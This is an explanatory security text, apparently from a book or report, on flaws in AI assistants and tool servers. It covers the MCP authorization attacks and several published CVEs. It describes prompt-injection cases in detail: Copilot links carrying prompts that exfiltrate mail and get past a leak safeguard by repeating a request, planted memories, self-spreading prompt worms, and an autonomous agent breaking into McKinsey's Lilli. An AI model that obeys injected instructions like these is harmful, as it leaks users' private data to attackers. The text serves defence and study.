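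Most vulnerabilities in AI software have nothing to do with the model's behaviour. Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, reviewed 2,888 public records of flaws in 230 open-source AI components. Only 41 required a model to take part in the attack. In twenty of these, the software ran code or expressions that the model had written. In seven it ran the model's database queries, and seven others depended on the model's choice of a tool or arguments. The rest involved displaying or parsing the model's output. The count is probably low, since the researchers left out unclear cases and companies rarely publish flaws in their private products. Twenty-one of the 41 were rated critical, a larger share than in any comparison group.

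Ma and colleagues turned the 41 flaws and 75 others from similar software into a benchmark called LiLCVE, and used it to test how well AI coding agents could repair them. They combined five agents with four models. A repair counted only if it stopped every version of the attack and left the program's normal features working. On average, the agents repaired 25.8% of the 41 flaws, in which the attack passes through a model, and about 37% of the other 75. Results on the 41 varied widely. The average includes GPT-4o, a model from 2024 that never repaired more than 15% of them, while the best combination, OpenHands with GPT-5.2-Codex, repaired 22. Current models may well do better.

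These flaws are harder to repair, as one in LlamaIndex, a popular framework, shows. It let a query written by the model create files on the server through a database command called ATTACH. A coding agent's repair blocked any query containing that word, including harmless ones, such as a query that used "attach" as a column name. The framework's developers instead used a database feature that requires permission before each operation, and refused permission for ATTACH. The database identifies which operation a query will perform, so the developers did not have to guess from its wording.

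Penetration tests, in which researchers attack a complete system, give higher failure rates. In *Penetration Testing of Agentic AI*, Nguyen and Husain (2025) built a mock university information service in two frameworks, AutoGen and CrewAI, and tried 13 attacks on five models in each. The models rejected 52.3% of the attacks in AutoGen and 30.8% in CrewAI, so the software around a model seems to affect what it will do. Nguyen and Husain credit AutoGen's design, in which one agent must explicitly hand a conversation to another, but they did not test that explanation separately.

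Not all of the remaining attacks did damage. Seven of the 13 only asked the assistant about its own set-up, such as the names of its tools. One was an ordinary request for a student's record, which Nguyen and Husain describe as a baseline. They also counted an attack as successful if the model attempted it but something outside the model blocked it. This is reasonable for measuring how readily a model attempts an attack, but it reveals little about whether an application is safe. The five models, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were already ageing when the paper appeared.

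### Repairing an order-lookup tool

The shop chatbot's fault can be repaired without changing the model. Suppose a shop gives its assistant this tool:

get_order(customer_number, order_number)

Anna is customer 2041 and has placed order 7310. Ben, who is customer 2042, tells the assistant that he is Anna's husband and gives it both of her numbers. The model puts them into a tool call, the server finds a matching order, and Ben learns where Anna lives. Ben's session identifies him as customer 2042, but the tool does not use that information.

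The developer first removes the customer number from the tool:

get_order(order_number)

The model can no longer state whose order it wants. When a tool call arrives, the orchestrator takes the customer number from the logged-in session and passes it to the function directly, without including it in the model's input or output. The function then runs a query that the developer has written in advance:

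SELECT status, delivery_date FROM orders WHERE order_number = ? AND customer_number = ?

The first question mark stands for the number in the tool call and the second for the number from the session. When Ben tries again, the database looks for an order numbered 7310 that belongs to customer 2042 and finds none. The result is the same whoever he claims to be, because his claim no longer reaches the query.

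If the model adds a customer number to the call anyway, the orchestrator should reject the call, since some frameworks pass unexpected arguments along. The reply should be the same whether an order doesn't exist or belongs to someone else. Otherwise, Ben could find out which order numbers are in use. The new query also leaves out the delivery address, which isn't needed to find out when a parcel will arrive.

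When a shop lets people buy without an account, their sessions contain no customer number. The server itself can email a code to the address on the order, check the code and record in the session that this visitor may see that one order. Access for support staff is harder to limit because they have to look up other people's orders. The server could limit each employee to customers with an open case, but this would cause some delay when a customer without one telephones.

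### Queries, addresses and commands

The question marks in the repaired query stand for parameters, which are useful even without an attacker. If a program pastes the name O'Brien into a query, the apostrophe ends the quoted text early and the query breaks. Passing the name as a parameter avoids this because the database treats the apostrophe as part of the name.

Parameterised queries do not restrict who may see a record. Nguyen and Husain's database tools all used them, but the tools for academic advice took a student number as an argument, so a model could still supply the wrong student's number. The order tool needed the session check as well as parameterised queries.

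Parameters also cannot help when the model writes the whole query, as an assistant for business analysts may have to. The company can then give the assistant a read-only database account limited to certain tables. Pedro and colleagues go further and rewrite each query before running it. If user 5 asks for her email address and the model's query covers everybody, their software replaces the table of users with a version that contains only user 5's row. They also use a second model to inspect query results for planted instructions. It caught 99.55% of 1,120 malicious prompts, missing about five. An attacker who can keep trying may find another prompt that it misses, so the account's permissions should still be narrow enough that a miss is tolerable.

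The safest tool for web requests builds the address itself instead of accepting one from the model. TicketOracle's assistant only needed information about concerts, so its tool could have taken a concert's name, checked it against the list of events and built the address from that. An assistant that has to open arbitrary pages needs a filter that blocks private addresses. The filter must check the IP address a domain name resolves to, because an attacker can register a harmless-looking name that points to the company's own machine. The tool should then connect to the IP address it checked, without looking the name up again, and repeat the check after every redirect.

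A filter inside one tool does not cover the assistant's other tools. In one of Nguyen and Husain's tests, Grok 2 wrote a Python program to contact Google's metadata service, which gives programs on a Google cloud machine information about that machine, including access credentials. The attempt failed because the test machine was not in Google's cloud. A filter in the web-browsing tool would not have checked this request, but a network rule would have, because it applies to everything the machine sends. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend blocking all outgoing connections except those the assistant needs. For example, if employees want the assistant to search the company's internal handbook, the network can allow connections to that one server.

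A command line is a single piece of text in which characters such as a semicolon can begin a second command. A tool that inserts model output into this text may therefore run more than its developer intended. Developers can avoid this by starting the program directly and passing each argument separately, as they would pass parameters to a database. They also have to restrict which programs and options the model may choose, because some programs can delete files or start other programs without a semicolon.

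### Permitted actions and wanted ones

An action can pass all these checks even if the user doesn't want it. Suppose the shop's assistant can also cancel orders, and a malicious review contains an instruction to cancel the reader's most recent one. When Anna asks about the reviews, the model calls the cancellation tool for order 7310. The session and the order are both hers and the query is parameterised, so the server cancels an order that she wanted to keep.

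The objection is correct, but it applies to fewer attacks than one might expect. No customer had permission to list or delete TicketOracle's users, and Ben had no right to see Anna's order. Permission checks stop attacks like these completely. They also limit the remaining attacks to actions the victim could have taken herself, though this offers little protection if the victim is an administrator. Errico gives the example of a calendar connection with full administrative rights over a company's accounts, and argues that judging context cannot make up for such excessive power.

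The remaining cases need a check like the one Errico proposes, which judges each action by the user's request and what the assistant has already read and done. The check can allow, refuse, change or postpone an action, or require stronger approval. It would normally refuse to let the assistant delete database records, but a user who has asked the assistant to clean up her test data presumably wants them deleted. Errico adds a separate category for actions that can't be judged from this context alone, such as replacing passwords outside the usual maintenance hours. The system suspends these actions until it has more information or a person has reviewed them.

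This would probably save Anna's order, because a question about reviews gives no reason to cancel anything. The check works less well when the user's request is vague. If Anna tells the assistant to "sort out my orders", she might want it to cancel one. If a model makes the decision and its input includes the malicious review, the review can influence the check as well as the assistant. Showing the model only the user's messages and the proposed action is safer, but then it can't judge a request such as "do what Tom's email says".

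For a few actions, the shop can ask the user for confirmation without relying on a model's judgment. The server could show Anna a button that says "Cancel order 7310, blue kettle, £40", with the details taken from its own database. Because the model can't press the button or change its wording, this avoids the forged approvals that Errico describes. The shop should keep such buttons for actions that are hard to reverse, since Anna may stop reading them if she sees them too often. It could also make cancellation easier to reverse by emailing her and holding the order for an hour. The warehouse would have to wait before selling the kettle to someone else, but Anna could get it back.

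## Tool servers and the Model Context Protocol

The shop wrote its own order and cancellation tools, so it could repair them itself. Many assistants also use tools that other companies run. For example, Anna may want her assistant to add tasks to the project planner she uses at work. The planner's company can make this possible by offering a tool server, a program that accepts tool calls from assistants and carries them out.

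The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is an open standard for these connections. The planner's company writes one server, and any assistant can use it if its orchestrator has an MCP client, the part that communicates with tool servers. In July 2026, the MCP project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software libraries (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Automated systems download the same library repeatedly, so the figure is evidence of wide use but doesn't measure how many servers exist.

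Some tool servers are remote, and the client contacts them over the web. Others are programs on the user's own computer.

### From a server's address to a tool's result

Suppose Anna gives her assistant the address of the planner's remote server. Under the current rules, in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the connection works as follows:

1. The client contacts the server without a token. The server refuses, and gives the address of a document that names its authorization server, the service that logs people in and issues tokens for the planner.
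2. The client reads that document, then the authorization server's description of itself, which includes the address of its login page.
3. The client opens the login page in Anna's browser. Its request names the client, the permissions it wants and the tool server where it will use the token.
4. Anna logs in and approves the request. The authorization server sends her browser back to the client with a code.
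5. The client exchanges the code for an access token, and sometimes a refresh token. It also sends a secret that proves it started this login, so a thief with only the code cannot use it.
6. The client asks the tool server for its list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, description and arguments.
7. The orchestrator adds the list to the model's input. When the model writes a tool call, the client sends the call to the server along with the token.
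8. The server checks the token, runs the tool and returns the result, which the orchestrator adds to the model's input.

| Credential | Who holds it | Where they send it |
|---|---|---|
| Anna's password | Anna | The authorization server |
| Login code | Anna's browser, then the client | The authorization server |
| Access token | The client | The tool server, with every request |
| Refresh token | The client | The authorization server |
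| Token for another company's service, if the tools need one | The tool server | That company's service |

The model needs none of these credentials, because the client adds the token to the web request after the model writes the call. However, the server's tool descriptions and results enter the model's input, so a malicious server can put a prompt injection in either.

The rules also help keep permissions narrow. The planner's server can tell the client that it needs only read permission. If the assistant later tries to change a task, the server refuses and specifies the extra permission needed, and the client then asks Anna for it. But if the server doesn't specify which permissions a request needs, the client asks for every permission on the server's published list.

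Authorization is optional in MCP, so a server can follow the protocol and still accept calls from anyone. The protocol's login procedure doesn't apply to local servers that exchange text directly with the client. These servers take their credentials from the environment, the settings a program receives when it starts. The credential is often a long-lived key stored in a configuration file.

### From sessions to handles

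Before July 2026, a client and a remote server began with a handshake. The server could then issue a session identifier, which the client sent with every later request. Servers used the session to keep data between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket.

*Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) explains why the MCP project removed sessions. The specification never defined how long a session lasted. ChatGPT opened a new one for every tool call, so a shopping basket stored in the session could disappear before the user added a second item. Most desktop programs kept one session until the user closed the program, so all of the user's conversations shared a basket.

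A server that needs to keep state between calls now returns a handle, an identifier that the model passes back as an ordinary argument. For example, a call to create_basket returns "bsk_a1b2c3", and the model includes that handle when it adds a pair of shoes. If Anna's assistant divides her shopping among several agents, they can share one basket while each uses a separate browser. With sessions, the agents would have had to share both the basket and the browser, or neither.

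Handles leak more easily than session identifiers because they appear in chat logs and in the instructions that one agent gives another. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes the resulting attack. An attacker who finds or guesses Anna's handle calls the tool with it, and the server changes her basket without checking who made the call. This is broken object-level access control (IDOR). The fix is the same as for the shop's order tool, except that the server takes the user's identity from the verified token instead of the login session.

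A server without logins can't check who is using a handle, so anyone who has the handle can use it. Alexander recommends that such servers generate handles with at least 128 bits of randomness, which makes them infeasible to guess, and make them expire.

Few servers should have trouble with the change. Alexander reports a survey in which a language model classified the code of 1,000 randomly selected open-source MCP servers. The survey found no use of session identifiers by the application in 90.0% of them, and only routine connection code in another 6.3%. A further 2.5% stored data under the session identifier, 0.7% used it to route requests, and 0.5% tied login information to it. The smallest group is only about five projects, so its share is uncertain. The survey is weak evidence of how safe public servers are, because it examined how source code used sessions, not whether running servers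 required a login.

The same revision changed how a server asks the user a question during a tool call. The server can now ask a question such as "Delete 3 files?" only while it is handling a request from the client. It can send the details of the pending action to the client, which returns them with the user's answer. The server then doesn't need to store the details, but it should sign them, for the same reason that a site should sign chat history kept in the browser.

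### Logins at the wrong authorization server

An assistant may deal with dozens of authorization servers, one for each tool server. In a mix-up attack, a malicious one obtains a code that a genuine one issued:

1. Anna's client starts a login with the attacker's authorization server.
2. The attacker's server redirects her browser to the planner's genuine login page, where she logs in.
3. The genuine server sends a code back to the client.
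4. The client still expects an answer from the attacker's server, so it sends the code there.
5. The attacker uses the code to get a token for Anna's planner.

The Model Context Protocol project (2026) says this kind of attack is more common when one client connects to many servers. Under the July revision, the client records which authorization server it chose in step 1. If the response in step 3 names a different server, the client must reject the response before sending the code anywhere.

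The protection is incomplete because authorization servers do not yet have to provide their names. If a server omits its name and hasn't advertised support for the check, the client continues with the login. The project expects to make the name compulsory in a later revision, since requiring it immediately would have broken logins at older servers.

According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a client must also keep the credentials it receives from each authorization server separate and never use them at another. The revision discourages dynamic registration, in which any program can sign itself up as a client by sending a request. Instead, a client identifies itself with the web address of a document that describes it. This makes impersonation harder, but the authorization server must fetch a web address supplied by an unknown client, which creates a risk of server-side request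 forgery (SSRF). The server therefore needs the same protection against requests to private addresses as an assistant's browsing tool.

### One approval shared by many clients

Some tool servers stand between assistants and another company's service. Suppose a small company called FileBridge offers tools for searching files that Anna keeps with a large storage company. Many assistants use FileBridge, but the storage company knows FileBridge as a single application with one identifier. An attacker can exploit that shared identifier:

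1. Anna connects her own assistant to FileBridge. The storage company asks whether FileBridge may read her files, and she agrees. It leaves a cookie in her browser to remember her approval.
2. The attacker registers a program with FileBridge and gives an address on the attacker's server as the place to send login codes.
3. Anna clicks a link from the attacker, which starts a login for the attacker's program.
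4. The login reaches the storage company under FileBridge's usual identifier. The storage company finds the cookie and skips the approval page.
5. FileBridge issues a login code for the attacker's program and sends it to the attacker's address.
6. The attacker exchanges the code for a FileBridge token and reads Anna's files.

FileBridge is a confused deputy because it acts for a program Anna never approved, using the access she gave FileBridge. The storage company did nothing unusual, since Anna had approved FileBridge.

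Under the Model Context Protocol guidance, FileBridge must show its own approval page for each new client before involving the storage company. The page must show the client's name, the permissions it wants and the address that will receive the code. The address matters because an attacker can register under the name of a familiar assistant. FileBridge must also set the cookie that marks the login as genuine only after Anna approves. If it sets the cookie when the page opens, an attacker may be able to send her past the approval page.

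This adds a second approval page, and some people will click through both. But without the new page, Anna has no chance to refuse. Moving away from dynamic registration will remove one of the conditions for the attack, though servers that still support it remain at risk.

### Tokens passed on to other services

FileBridge could avoid managing its own logins by accepting Anna's token for the storage company and forwarding it unchanged. The protocol forbids this practice, known as token passthrough.

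A server that takes this shortcut may accept tokens meant for other services. Suppose Anna also uses a photo-printing service that holds a token for her storage account. If someone steals that token and FileBridge doesn't check its audience, the thief can use FileBridge's tools as Anna. Hacktron may have relied on a similar mistake with proofs of login to get from OpenAI's forum to staff accounts.

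Forwarding the token also weakens the storage company's controls. Its logs may list requests that came through FileBridge under the photo-printing service's identity, which makes an investigation harder. Download limits on FileBridge may not apply, because the storage company cannot tell that FileBridge is making the requests.

A safe tool server accepts only tokens issued for itself and uses a separate token for the service behind it. The client names the tool server when it requests a token, but this ties the token to that server only if the authorization server supports the feature (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

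The drawback of the separate token is that FileBridge now has to store a credential for every user's files. An attacker who breaks into FileBridge could steal all of these credentials, as happened with Drift.

### Four flaws in MCP software

In October 2025, JFrog's *CVE-2025-6515 Prompt Hijacking Attack* described session identifiers that an attacker could predict in oatpp-mcp, a library that adds MCP to a C++ web server framework. The library used each session's memory address as its identifier. When a session ended, the next user's session could get the same address, and therefore the same identifier.

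An attacker could open and close many sessions, note their identifiers and wait for the server to assign one to another user. If the attacker then sent requests with that identifier, the server would deliver the answers to the other user's assistant. Clients usually number their requests and ignore answers with unexpected numbers, but many count up from a low number, so the attacker could try several numbers until one matched.

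JFrog demonstrated the attack with Claude and a test server that recommended Python packages. When the user asked for an image-processing package, Claude presented the attacker's choice instead of the server's recommendation. Installing it could have run the attacker's code. The attack required network access to the server and worked only with an older method of sending messages over the web. JFrog's advisory, *JFSA-2025-001494691* (2025), rates the flaw 6.8 out of 10 and lists no fixed version. GCVE (2025) recorded no known exploitation when the flaw became public.

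Session identifiers should be random, but even random ones can leak. Alexander notes that the official Python library for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) sent requests to a session by its identifier alone, without checking that the user making the request had created the session. Any other logged-in user who obtained the identifier could take over the session. An earlier version of MCP's *Security Best Practices* therefore advised servers to tie each session to a user. That advice still matters because newer clients can use the old protocol with servers that haven't been updated.

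The program mcp-remote let assistants that supported only local tool servers, as Claude Desktop then did, connect to remote ones. JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) describes how a malicious server could run commands on the user's computer by supplying a crafted login page address during the connection. To open the page in a browser, mcp-remote passed the address to a helper library, which on Windows inserted it into a command for PowerShell, a command-line program. PowerShell could then run part of the address as another command.

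This was ordinary command injection, and it happened before the user logged in or the model wrote a tool call. On Macs and Linux computers, the attacker could start programs but had less control over what they did. If a user connected to a legitimate server without encryption, someone on the same local network could also carry out the attack by changing the server's reply. JFrog scored the flaw, CVE-2025-6514, at 9.6. It affected versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15, and version 0.1.16 had fixed it by July 2025. GCVE (2025) recorded no known exploitation at that time.

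To prevent such attacks, a client should accept only ordinary web addresses for login pages and open them without using a command line. A client that runs on an assistant company's own servers must also refuse private addresses, as TicketOracle's tool should have done.

A third flaw exposed a local service to the web. MCP Inspector, a tool for testing MCP servers, ran a helper program on the developer's computer that could start other programs and did not require a login (CVE-2025-49596). A malicious page open in the developer's browser could therefore send it a command. The same-origin policy didn't prevent this, because it limits which replies a page can read, and the attack only needed to send a request. The attack resembles cross-site request forgery (CSRF), but it didn't rely on a login cookie. Version 0.14.1 fixed the flaw in June 2025.

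A web page can send requests to a service on a developer's own computer, which developers sometimes assume only they can reach. Browsers normally stop the page from reading the replies, but DNS rebinding gets around this limit. The attacker's domain name first points to the attacker's server and then to the developer's computer, so the browser treats the local service as part of the attacker's site. A local server can avoid both attacks by communicating with the client through standard input and output instead of listening on a network port. If it needs a port, it should require a token.

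In June 2025 Asana, which makes project-management software, found that its live MCP server could show one customer's data to users at other companies, and took the server offline to repair it. The older equivalent is broken access control between customers, as at McHire, although a cache that mixes up users' data, as ChatGPT's did in 2023, could have the same effect.

| Software | Older web flaw | Missing protection | Evidence |
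|---|---|---|---|
| oatpp-mcp | Session hijacking | Random identifiers tied to a user | Researchers' demonstration |
| mcp-remote | Command injection | A check on the login address, opened without a command line | Researchers' demonstration |
| MCP Inspector | Close to CSRF | A login for the local service | Disclosed flaw |
| Asana's MCP server | Broken access control between customers | Separation of customers' data | Exposure in a live product |

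### One protocol and many holders of tokens

A common protocol lets developers repair authorization in one place. The project updated its main libraries for TypeScript, Python, Go and C# on the same day it released the July revision. A developer who uses one of them can get the check against mix-up attacks without understanding the attack. If every assistant had its own way of connecting to every service, each company would have to find and fix the problem separately.

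Employers could also block a dangerous tool for all their staff with one network rule, because each web request to a server must now include the tool's name in its header, where network equipment can easily read it. Servers must reject requests whose header and body name different tools, so an assistant cannot get around the rule by putting a harmless tool's name in the header.

The benefits arrive slowly, however, because publishing a revision does not update the servers already running. Better login rules also do not help servers that require no login. Shared code can also spread a mistake, as the Python library did when it failed to check who owned a session.

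The case against MCP is that it makes connecting so easy that people will give access to many small companies. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of hardware protections for AI agents, points out that agents hold credentials and work across systems that no single party fully controls. If Anna uses ten servers like FileBridge, and each has an independent 1% chance of losing its tokens in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 9.6%.

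Forough and his co-authors survey processors that can keep code and credentials in protected memory, which even the company running the machine cannot reach. Such a processor can also prove which program it is running before anyone sends it a secret. These protections would help if an intruder took control of FileBridge's cloud provider, but not if FileBridge's own program handed files to the wrong customer, because the processor protects a program whether or not it is correct. The survey finds no established system that combines these protections for a whole agent.

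Abandoning the protocol would not remove the risk from many small servers. With a private connection method, FileBridge would still need access to Anna's files and would probably have to design its own login procedure. A common protocol is the better choice if users and employers limit who holds the tokens.

Users can avoid giving an intermediary access to their data by choosing a server run by the company that already stores it. If Anna's storage company offers its own MCP server, no intermediary needs a token for her files. Such a server can still leak data, as the fault in Asana's showed. Many services don't offer their own server, and Anna would then have to decide whether searching her files through the assistant is worth trusting another company with them.

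## What automation adds to ordinary web vulnerabilities

Singh and colleagues argue that assistants amplify old web flaws such as guessable record numbers, but their survey doesn't measure the increase.

The claim also combines five effects that need separate evidence. An assistant can reach several accounts, turn one instruction into a chain of actions, keep an instruction for later, and pass it on to other users. Attackers can also use AI to find flaws faster, in assistants or other software.

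### The same click on a shop and on an assistant

Suppose a shop's website has no protection against cross-site request forgery (CSRF). Anna clicks a link to a hostile page, which makes her browser submit the shop's form for changing a delivery address. The attacker had to choose that change in advance. The same-origin policy keeps the hostile page from reading the shop's reply, so the attacker learns nothing about Anna from it.

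Now suppose the link opens Anna's assistant with a prompt in the address, and the assistant runs it immediately. The prompt is an instruction to find her latest messages about passwords and send them to the attacker's server inside a web address. Assume she has connected a mailbox with 20,000 messages, a drive with 3,000 files and a calendar with 1,000 events. Twelve messages match, one web address can hold five of them, and nothing interrupts the assistant.

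| | Shop | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks by Anna | 1 | 1 |
| Actions that follow | 1 (change the address) | 3 (search, select, send) |
| Records within reach | 1 | 24,000 |
| Records read | 0 | 12 |
| Records sent to the attacker | 0 | 5 |

The 24,000 figure comes from the permissions Anna granted, and the five from what the assistant did with them. Reports of attacks often quote only the first kind of figure, which is larger. If she had connected only her calendar, the assistant would have found no mail when given the same prompt.

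The assistant also reads its search results and acts on them, so the attacker doesn't need to know what is in the mailbox. An attacker could do the same on an ordinary webmail site with cross-site scripting (XSS), but would need a way to run code on that site and a script written for its pages. With the assistant, the attacker needs only a link and a few sentences of English, which work on all three services.

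### Instructions that arrive after the click

Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes an attack on Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer assistant. The victim clicked a genuine Microsoft link that contained a prompt, and Copilot ran it in the victim's logged-in session. The prompt instructed Copilot to fetch a page from the researchers' server and follow its instructions. Each page contained instructions to send another piece of information to a given address.

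In this way the server collected the user's name, local time and location, then what Copilot had learned about the user, then a summary of the last conversation. One click led to at least five transfers, and the chain continued even if the user closed the tab. Anyone who inspected the original link would have seen only the first instruction.

Varonis adds that a server could choose each question based on the previous answers, for example by asking about clients after learning that the victim was a lawyer. The published sequence is fixed, so it doesn't demonstrate this, but the claim is plausible.

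Copilot had a safeguard against such leaks, but it covered only the first request. When the researchers had Copilot send a secret phrase to a web address, it removed the phrase. They then told it to do everything twice, and the second request included the phrase. A programmer could make the same mistake in any application by checking only the first of several requests. Microsoft had patched the flaw by 14 January 2026, according to *Microsoft Copilot Reprompt Attack Enables Stealthy Data Exfiltration* (Underhill, 2026). The flaw did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot, where Varonis later found SearchLeak.

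Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes an attack on the same consumer product that also reached connected accounts, including Gmail, Google Drive and Google Calendar. A prompt in a link normally filled Copilot's input box and the user had to press Enter to submit it, but an undocumented setting in the link removed that step. In one test, Copilot retrieved the full text of an email that contained a password. Copilot could then put such text into a web address and open that address, which looked like an ordinary request to summarise a page in network traffic.

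The flaw was that Copilot treated every prompt in the session as the user's own, the same mistake that makes CSRF possible. Gmail worked as designed, and the user had agreed to let Copilot read the mail. Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on 18 August 2026. Varonis has seen no evidence that anyone exploited it.

### Changes that outlast the attack

Like Rehberger's documents, CoSnitch could also plant memories, using hidden text in a web page that the user asked Copilot to summarise. A planted memory stayed until the user deleted it from the memory settings, even if they changed their password or ended every session. In one demonstration, a planted memory made Copilot say that a known software flaw posed no risk.

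Attacks on ordinary websites can also have lasting effects. An attacker who forges a forwarding rule in Anna's webmail may keep receiving her messages after she changes her password. The rule reliably does one thing, while a planted memory can affect answers on any subject, but only when the model follows it.

Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, compare such attacks to malware and call the malicious prompts "promptware". They divide an attack into seven stages: getting text into the model's input, overcoming the model's restrictions, exploring what the application can do, persisting, establishing remote control, moving to other systems, and causing the final harm. An attack can skip stages. They apply this scheme to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026.

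| Period | Cases | With persistence | With movement to other systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 5 | 3 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 12 | 8 |

The persistence figure for 2024 is the number of cases marked in the paper's list of incidents, though its text gives both five and six. The paper also puts the number of attacks with four or more stages at 21 in the abstract, 15 in the introduction and 22 in a table. No attack had more than five stages.

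Only two of the 36 cases, Reprompt and ZombAI, involved remote control through prompts alone. ZombAI, a 2024 demonstration, planted a memory that made ChatGPT keep fetching new commands from GitHub.

These counts are weak evidence that real-world attacks are increasing, because the researchers chose prominent cases, many of them demonstrations, and assistants gained memory and connectors during the same years. The counts do show that persistence is possible in many products.

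### Text that copies itself to other users

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to the next. In 2024, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, built one out of text and named it Morris II, after the internet worm of 1988. It targeted email assistants that save incoming messages and retrieve relevant ones when drafting a reply:

1. The attacker emails Anna a message containing the worm, and her assistant saves it.
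2. Anna later asks for a draft to Ben, and the assistant retrieves the attacker's message as background.
3. The model follows the instructions in it, adding private details from her other mail and a copy of the instructions to the draft.
4. Anna sends the draft, and Ben's assistant saves it.

The attacker never receives the private details, which go to whoever Anna writes to. The researchers therefore describe the aim as embarrassing people.

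The researchers tested the worm on an email program they had built, using 100 messages from each of 20 employees of Enron, the bankrupt energy company whose email is public. When the assistant retrieved 20 messages for each draft, about one draft in five carried the worm onward, both for replies and for drafts that expanded the user's own text. Drafts written from a subject line alone carried it less often because the assistant retrieved the worm less often. Once retrieved, the worm copied itself and leaked data more than 90% of the time through 11 successive users, then became less reliable.

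Whether a worm keeps spreading depends on how many people each victim infects. If each victim sends assistant-written emails to ten new people who have the same kind of assistant, a one-in-five infection rate produces two new infections, and the worm grows. If only half of those people have such an assistant, each victim infects only one person, and the worm barely sustains itself. The copied instructions were visible in the draft, so a user who read it before sending could have stopped the worm, but the experiment did not include such users.

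*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the experiment showed the attack was feasible but was not an outbreak on public email systems. Cohen and colleagues also built a filter that checked each draft for instructions copied from the model's input. It caught every worm in the main test and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless drafts.

Agents that talk to one another can send messages without a human. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked OpenClaw agents on a private test network. A message led an agent to write the worm into its own configuration file, which OpenClaw loads every time it starts. The agent then sent the worm to other agents in its group chats.

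Across 2,250 trials, the worm installed itself, ran and spread 63% of the time. The rate ranged from 40% with Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with Minimax-M2.5. In a separate test, the worm was still in the configuration file after five restarts in all 90 trials. When agents passed it on in their own words, it weakened and lasted three hops on average. When they recommended an infected add-on instead, it lasted 4.8 hops, close to the test's limit of five.

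Zhang and colleagues also project how the worm would spread among 40,000 agents. They took the success rates from their trials but assumed that every agent meets five others each round. In the projection, 37% to 58% of agents remain infected even if owners clean half of the infected agents every round. A real network where agents mostly talk to their owners would have fewer infections.

### An old flaw in McKinsey's assistant

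On 28 February 2026, an AI agent made by the security start-up CodeWall broke into Lilli, an assistant that the consulting firm McKinsey built for its staff. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* describes a series of familiar faults. Lilli's server had public documentation for more than 200 endpoints, the addresses that programs use to send it requests, and 22 of them required no login. One of these 22 saved users' searches in a database.

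Each request contained named fields, such as a field called "search" with the value "steel prices". The server passed the values to the database safely as parameters but pasted the field names into the SQL query. The agent saw its own field names repeated in error messages and recognised an SQL injection flaw. After 15 attempts, the database began to return live data. Parameters cannot replace column names, so a server has to check field names against a fixed list.

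CodeWall says the attack took the agent two hours. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that it cost about $20 in model usage, and that McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed the flaw for more than two years. The widely used scanner OWASP ZAP also missed it. Price set the terms for choosing the target by asking a model to suggest prominent organisations with public policies on reporting flaws, although CodeWall describes the attack as having no human in the loop.

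CodeWall reported the flaw on 1 March, and McKinsey closed the open endpoints the next day. On 11 March McKinsey (2026) said its investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, had found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised person had accessed client data. That statement does not cover employee data, and CodeWall says its agent retrieved at least one real employee identifier.

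CodeWall claims access to 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts. The commentary *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026) objects that the company doesn't distinguish between records the agent could have reached, records it read and records it copied. The required speed supports the objection, since the agent would have had to read about 6,500 messages a second to read them all in two hours, which is implausible through an injection flaw of this kind. The 46.5 million figure is probably a count of rows in the database.

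The message figure is believable as a count of rows. McKinsey has said that Lilli handles more than 500,000 prompts a month. At 500,000 a month, 30 months of prompts with one reply each would make 30 million messages, and heavier use or stored intermediate steps could account for the rest. The figure for files may be a count of file names. CyberMaterial reports McKinsey as saying that the names were visible but the sensitive files themselves remained secure.

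Lilli's model played no part in the break-in, but D'Angelo concludes in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* that the AI part of the system affected how much damage was possible. The database also held the instructions that determined how Lilli answered, and CodeWall says the flaw would have let an attacker rewrite them. One change could have affected the advice that thousands of consultants received. CodeWall did not report making one.

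The case is good evidence that an AI agent can find a flaw that other tests missed. It doesn't show how much faster AI is than a human tester, because CodeWall didn't report giving a human the same task or say how many targets its agent failed on. Hacktron's use of Claude against OpenAI's forum has the same limit.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a controlled experiment in which a worm used a language model to plan its attacks on a test network. In seven-day runs without human help, it correctly identified an average of 31.3 vulnerabilities and spread to an average of 20.4 machines. It read published warnings to exploit three flaws disclosed after the model's training ended. Taking two weeks to install a patch is therefore more dangerous than before, even for machines that don't run an assistant.

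An assistant may also help attackers find its own flaws. In the CoSnitch research, Copilot explained why a link could not run a prompt automatically, and in doing so revealed the undocumented setting that could make this happen. A human programmer might also reveal such a detail, but anyone could question Copilot repeatedly.

### Refusals, confirmations and patches

An attack with more steps has more chances to fail. If four steps each succeed 80% of the time, independently, all four succeed only 41% of the time. If the assistant also asks the user before sending anything, and users refuse half of the malicious requests, the success rate falls to about 20%. A forged request to the shop takes only one step, and the user isn't asked to approve it.

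Models sometimes refuse to carry out attacks. Two of the seven models in the TicketOracle experiment never completed one. In the AgentWorm trials, Kimi-K2.5 often accepted the worm into its configuration file but declined to run the worm's commands at the next start. An agent that declined could still pass the worm on, though, and attackers can try again. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the worm succeeded in 54% of trials on the first attempt and 78% within three attempts.

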